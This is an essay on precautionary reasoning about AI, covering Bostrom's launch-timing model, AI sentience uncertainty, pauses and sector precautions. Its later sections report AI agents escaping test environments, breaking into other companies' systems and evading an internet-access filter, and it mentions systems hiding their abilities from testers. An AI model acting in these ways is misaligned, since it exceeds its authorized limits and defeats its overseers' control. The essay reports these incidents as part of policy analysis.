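Industry groups object to precautionary rules for AI partly because they think the feared disasters are imaginary. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from models more advanced than any that existed then. The Chamber of Progress, which represents technology companies, said the bill would make developers engage in "speculative fiction" about machines running amok, and the California Chamber of Commerce said it would discourage innovation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Since then, AI agents have escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' systems, so small-scale loss of control is harder to dismiss as fiction. Nothing so far has come close to the mass casualties the bill was meant to prevent.

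The legal scholar John McGinnis makes a better argument for waiting. He compares the substantial benefits he expects from AI with a danger experts disagree about, and suggests that governments put off regulating for existential risk until they know more. This is sensible if they will learn enough before the danger arrives. When small island states faced the same argument about climate change in 1991, Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations replied that "the proof, we fear, will kill us". McGinnis would need some reason to expect that people will get an earlier warning about AI.

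Druzin and colleagues answer the economic objection by distinguishing cost-effectiveness from cost-benefit analysis. The Rio wording calls for cost-effective measures, which means reaching a given level of protection as cheaply as possible. It does not require governments to show that the protection is worth more than it costs. The distinction is real, but governments still have to choose the level of protection, and it is hard to see how they could do so responsibly without considering what people would give up. Even the European Commission, which puts health ahead of economic considerations, expects officials to examine benefits and costs.

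### What if nobody can tell whether the evidence is strong enough?

All of these versions of the principle need some way to tell when the evidence is sufficient. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, argues that sometimes there isn't one. He considers whether AI systems are sentient, meaning that they have experiences that feel good or bad to them. People might cause suffering on an industrial scale if they wrongly assume that the systems aren't sentient, and will waste resources that could have helped people or animals if they wrongly assume that the systems are.

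A common precautionary answer is to take inexpensive protective measures once the chance of sentience passes some threshold. If the threshold is 5% and the best estimate for a system is 8%, but anything from 0.1% to 40% would be reasonable, nobody can say whether the system passes. The philosopher Jonathan Birch asks whether the chance would be "irresponsible to ignore" instead of giving a number. This is closer to how people make such judgements, but two careful people could still disagree about the same system. McClelland doubts that the estimates will improve much, because scientists have no accepted way to explain why anything is conscious.

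The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a moratorium on developing AI that might be conscious. It would be hard to apply, because people would have to agree on which systems might be conscious. Some experts confidently rule out consciousness in today's language models, and others don't.

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe vary about as widely, but this matters less when the remedy is cheap. Spending $1 to prevent a $1,000 loss is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 0.1%, while spending $100 is worthwhile only if it is above 10%. McClelland's objection is therefore strongest against precautionary arguments for expensive measures, such as halting a whole line of research.

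His own solution is to ask an easier question, which is whether an AI has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. If it has none, it isn't sentient. Biologists can similarly conclude that sharks don't experience colour, because sharks lack the eye cells needed to tell colours apart, and they don't have to decide first whether sharks are conscious. The answer for AI would still be uncertain, but ordinary research could reduce the uncertainty.

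People could approach AI catastrophe in a similar way. It is very hard to find out what an advanced system's goals are, but easier to test how much damage it could do if they were bad. A system that could do little damage would need few precautions whatever its goals were, though testers would have to make sure it wasn't hiding its abilities. The damage also depends on how much people rely on AI, which they can investigate without knowing its goals. A health ministry could switch off the AI in one hospital for a day and see whether the staff could still treat their patients.

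## What does caution cost, and which precautions are worth it?

Switching off a hospital's AI for a day as a precaution does little harm, but holding back advanced AI for ten years could do a great deal, because people might die of diseases it would have cured. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how long people now alive should be willing to wait for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

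### A risky operation

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will die of the disease without it. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a player who puts down the gun is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day.

His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence succeeds, everybody gets the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and can expect to live about 1,400 more years. If it fails, everybody dies at once. If the chance of failure is $x$, launching superintelligence now lengthens the average life when $(1-x)\times1400>40$, which is true for any $x$ below 97%.

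That calculation leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. In a fuller version, people die at a rate of $m_0=1/40$ a year before the launch and $m_1=1/1400$ after a successful one. The risk of failure starts at $p_0$ and shrinks at a rate $r$. The best time to launch is then

$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

years from now, or immediately if the formula gives a negative number. The table shows some of the resulting delays.

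| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Rearranging the formula shows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to $(m_0-m_1)/(m_0+r)$, whatever the initial risk was. If the risk falls by 10% a year, they should launch when it reaches about 19%. Another year of safety work would then lower the risk by about two percentage points, but one person in 40 would die during that year, and an immediate launch would have saved about four fifths of them. The gain and loss from waiting would be about equal. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, people should launch at 69%, because waiting lowers the risk so little.

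Few people would accept a 69% chance that everybody dies. This result comes partly from counting 1,400 years of life as 35 times as valuable as 40, whereas most people would refuse a coin toss between death and twice as many years of life. Bostrom allows for this in a later version of the model, using an estimate from health economics, and the delays change only modestly. But the choice of estimate matters a great deal. In the simplest calculation, somebody who values 1,400 years 14 times as highly as 40, roughly what his estimate implies, would still accept a 93% risk, while somebody who values them only 1.4 times as highly would accept no more than 30%.

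The risk people should accept also depends on how long they have left to live. If the risk falls by 10% a year, someone with ten years left should want to launch once it reaches 48%, and someone with sixty years left should want to wait until it reaches 13%. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people generally have reason to want superintelligence sooner, and that a policy giving priority to the worst off would shorten the wait.

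He advises developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it, because researchers can learn most from the finished system. He assumes that once it exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year, and much more slowly after that. In a scenario where the system is five years away and the risk starts at 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the assumed fast progress ends. Many of his other results fall on the same two dates, so they mostly reflect his guess about when safety work slows down. The advice to pause when researchers can learn most doesn't depend on those dates.

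Tests can improve on a fixed pause. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, they lengthen the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 but cut the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, they shorten the wait by about two years. Both findings assume that whoever is in charge would delay a launch after a bad test result.

### Who counts, and who decides?

Bostrom's calculation covers only people alive today. Haggstrom finds this striking in *Full speed ahead!* because Bostrom's earlier work helped found longtermism, which gives great weight to the vast number of people who might live in the far future. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and says he would not defend the narrower view as the whole truth.

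Including them changes the answer greatly. If only humanity's survival mattered, individual deaths during the wait would not count against waiting, but other threats to humanity would. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that delay tends to reduce the total risk of extinction if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others, which a successful superintelligence could reduce. Suppose those other risks add up to a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, superintelligence would end them, and the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The best time to launch would then be when the risk from AI reaches about 0.9%, which would take about 38 years instead of nine.

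In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger risks. Such people could use better safety techniques to launch AGI sooner, so these techniques might not always make humanity safer.

In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk everything for a slim chance of immortality. Another replied that people's spending and falling birth rates show that they care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants. That seems true, but many people would still refuse to risk their grandchildren's lives to extend their own. Bostrom answers that caring about grandchildren favours a later launch and caring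 about parents an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out.

A heart patient can consent to a risky operation, but a company that launches superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, and suspects that most people would be appalled by the odds. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that anyone can analyse the trade-offs without settling who should decide. This is fair, but risky surgery is acceptable largely because patients consent to it.

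The promised benefits are uncertain too. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest calculation would fall from 97% to 33%. In the version with safety progress of 10% a year and a starting risk of 50%, the best delay would rise from about nine to about 20 years. Delay would also do less harm if weaker AI could provide most of the medical progress. Bostrom agrees that an effective treatment for ageing, found without superintelligence, could justify waiting much longer.

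### Patients who cannot wait

Brain implants already help a few paralysed people, which makes it easier to see what patients would lose if approval were delayed. Many people with ALS die within a few years of diagnosis. If regulators took two more years to approve an implant, some of them would die before they could get one. One trial participant reached 22 words a minute with an implant. At that speed, a person typing for an hour a day could write about 480,000 words in a year. A year's delay would deprive each patient of that much writing, minus whatever they could write by other means, such as an eye tracker.

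Approving implants too early could also harm patients, because they require brain surgery and companies have tested their devices on only a few dozen people. Careful trials are therefore much easier to justify than a ban, especially since they give some patients access while regulators gather evidence.

A proportionate restriction on implants for healthy people would exempt patients, but patients might still lose out if investors had counted on sales to both groups. The economist Gans (2024) cites research in which implant patenting fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law. The figure is for patents on medical implants in general, not treatments, but it suggests that companies can respond strongly to a legal risk before anyone knows its size.

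### Is caution just a preference for the present?

People may also oppose a change simply because they are used to things as they are. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) describe a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. About 60% of the customers with reliable service preferred to keep it, and 58% of those with unreliable but cheaper service preferred to keep theirs. Fewer than 6% of either group wanted the other group's service.

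Their test for this bias is to imagine the opposite change. If someone thinks more of something would be bad, we ask whether less of it would be bad too. If she says yes, she has to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it. Most levels aren't, so if she can't explain it, we may suspect she prefers the present level only because it is familiar.

Bostrom and Ord had genetic enhancement of intelligence in mind, but the test also works for everyday uses of AI. Suppose a health minister opposes giving doctors more AI and would also oppose taking away what they have. She could pass the test by showing that either change would disrupt hospitals too much, or that the expected harm of using more AI is greater than the expected benefit. The test doesn't apply to someone who thinks pupils already use chatbots too much, because she doesn't favour the present level.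 People who oppose slowing AI down, and would also oppose a government programme to speed it up, need to explain why a few competing companies have arrived at the right pace.

The test is less useful for very large changes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge. Today's use of AI is unlikely to be better than both slightly more and slightly less, but the best level could plausibly lie between today's and a complete merger of people with machines. The test also doesn't fit choices without a matching opposite, such as whether to accept a chance of extinction.

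It also doesn't expose a bias in someone who refuses an irreversible step so that he can decide later, when he knows more. Bostrom and Ord respond to worries about risk by pointing out that unknown consequences can be good as well as bad. A tribe of early hominins debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans could not have foreseen literature or music. But if the tribe could not have reversed the change and would have learned more by waiting, Arrow and Fisher's argument for delay would still have applied.

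### Why faster progress can justify slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Many sectors can adopt a new technology, and society gradually learns how harmful it is. If serious harm appears, a sector that has already adopted it may be unable to go back. The best policy is therefore gradual adoption, usually slow at first and faster later, as time without serious harm gives people more reason to think the technology safe.

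One might expect a faster-improving technology to deserve faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman find that the opposite can be true when the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. A simplified example shows why. Suppose that adopting AI a year early brings a sector a gain of 1, but carries a 2% chance that harm appears during the year and the sector is stuck with it. The harm starts at 1 a year and grows at the same rate as the technology, $g$. If people discount the future at 5% a year, the expected harm is

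$$0.02\times\frac{1}{0.05-g}.$$

Without growth this is 0.4, so the sector should adopt early. With growth of 4% it is 2, twice the gain, so the sector should wait. The sector can still adopt the technology next year and get the later growth, so waiting gives up only one year's gain, while early adoption risks a harm that grows for ever.

If that year's gain were 3 instead of 1, early adoption would be worthwhile even with 4% growth. A hospital using AI to find a treatment for a fatal disease might gain that much, while an office using it to write reports might not. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a single rule for every sector helps, because firms ignore some of the damage they do to others, but is generally not enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, they tentatively favour a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

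Their argument, like Arrow and Fisher's, depends on people learning about the harm in time. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends small experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit them. In a reprint of the article, Gans also calls for institutions and infrastructure that make it easier to stop using AI.

### Six precautions compared

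People can take many precautions without stopping AI development.

| Precaution | Main cost | How easily could people end it? | Main danger it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged trials and removable brain implants | Patients and buyers wait longer | Easily, though the lost time is gone | Injury, and coercion through implants |
| Practising skills without AI | Slower or worse work during practice | At once | Loss of skill |
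| Limits on chatbots built to create attachment | Some lonely people lose company they value | Fairly easily | Dependence and manipulation |
| Protecting neural data | Less data for improving implants | Easily | Surveillance and coercion |
| Keeping people able to run essential services | Extra staff, training and drills | Easily, but it is hard to restart | Gradual disempowerment, and takeover by AI |
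| Pausing the most capable systems | Later benefits, and rivals may catch up | Easily for one company, less so for a worldwide ban | Takeover by misaligned AI |

All of these except a pause also protect people against ordinary problems, such as a power cut or a careless company, so they can be worthwhile even if an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, provided the rules are sensible. A pause is harder to justify unless the risk is substantial and extra time would reduce it.

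**Brain implants and neural data.** Companies could continue to start with patients, who have the most to gain. In healthy people, they could test devices that only read brain signals before any that stimulate the brain. Making the devices removable helps only if people can manage without them. For example, having an implant removed won't help a woman much if her employer still expects her to work at the speed it allowed.

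Rules on neural data do not require anyone to delay an operation. In October 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In August 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete the data its headset had recorded from Guido Girardi, a former senator. The order covered only one man's data, but it showed that a citizen could enforce the protection against a foreign company.

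UNESCO's member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent, advises against non-medical use by children and warns against employers using the technology to monitor their staff. It isn't binding on governments, and a dictator could ignore both it and a constitution. But if companies had been required to delete old brain recordings, he would have fewer to seize.

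These rules could also slow medical progress if governments drafted them badly. Neuralink, for example, trains its software on participants' recordings. A rule that let patients donate their data for research but forbade companies to sell it would preserve most of the medical benefit.

**Companion chatbots.** China's rules on AI services that imitate human personalities took effect on 15 July 2026. A December 2025 draft would have required companies to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and banned them from designing services to replace human contact or cause addiction. There is a good case for such limits, because people tend to rate conversations that could disempower them more highly than average, so companies have little commercial reason to change them.

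Companies withdrawing products was the first visible effect. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customized humanlike agents ahead of the rules. Disabling them prevents new attachments but could hurt people who are already attached, so phasing them out would be kinder. The draft also banned content that endangers national security. A government that can decide what a companion may say could use that power to manipulate people, which is one of the dangers such limits should prevent.

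**Skills and essential services.** Practice without AI can harm the people it is meant to protect. Suppose doctors perform 5% of colonoscopies without AI to keep up their skill. On the Danish figures, about six in every 1,000 patients overall would have adenomas missed that doctors would have found with AI. Suppose also that this practice fully prevented the drop of six percentage points in detection seen in Poland. AI would still have to be unexpectedly unavailable for more than about a tenth of procedures before the practice saved more diagnoses than it lost. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid this problem, but nobody has shown how much practice is enough.

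Individual skill isn't enough to keep essential services running without AI. A power company also needs enough trained people on duty, instructions they can follow and equipment that still accepts manual control. It could find out what is missing by running part of its network by hand on a quiet night, when a mistake would affect few customers. Governments could run such tests alongside the monitoring Mohseni recommends, which would track how much AI still depends on people. The tests would also make a later pause more realistic, because a government can't shut down a dangerous system that its hospitals need to keep working.

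### What happened when companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its latest models' training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 31 August Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

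On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The company said it would resume training only when confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for release in October that had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

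The September incident shows that the August pause had not solved the problem, though nobody can tell how the same training would have gone without the pause. The pauses also halted some testing, which is understandable when tests have led to break-ins. But a pause is most useful if researchers spend it studying the system, so companies that stop testing need a safer way to test.

These were voluntary pauses by leading companies, the kind Bostrom considers least likely to backfire. They need no new authority to enforce them, and they tend to end when a competitor catches up. That also limits what they can achieve, since he estimates that the leader is only a few months ahead.

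A pause can even increase the danger if a less careful developer takes the lead. Suppose the leader's next system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, which a year's work would reduce to 6%, while its rival's system has a 20% chance. If the rival overtakes the leader during that year with probability $x$, the overall risk is

$$6(1-x)+20x=6+14x$$

per cent. The pause makes people safer only if $x$ is below about 29%. In practice the leader would have to guess all of these numbers, and it has a commercial reason to guess that its rival is close behind and careless.

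If a government imposes the pause, developers might move abroad or into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause. If the computing power available for training doubled every year, a company that resumed after three years could jump to eight times as much, and people would have had no chance to learn from the systems in between. A pause that began too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to accept another when one was needed.

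An international agreement would make it harder for a rival to overtake, but governments would need a way to catch cheats. Bostrom worries that strict worldwide enforcement could lead towards totalitarian government, or turn a temporary pause into a permanent ban. He sees fewer dangers in the United States and China agreeing to suspend large training runs for a short, fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle. In September 2026 the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents, but this falls far short of letting inspectors into each other's data centres.
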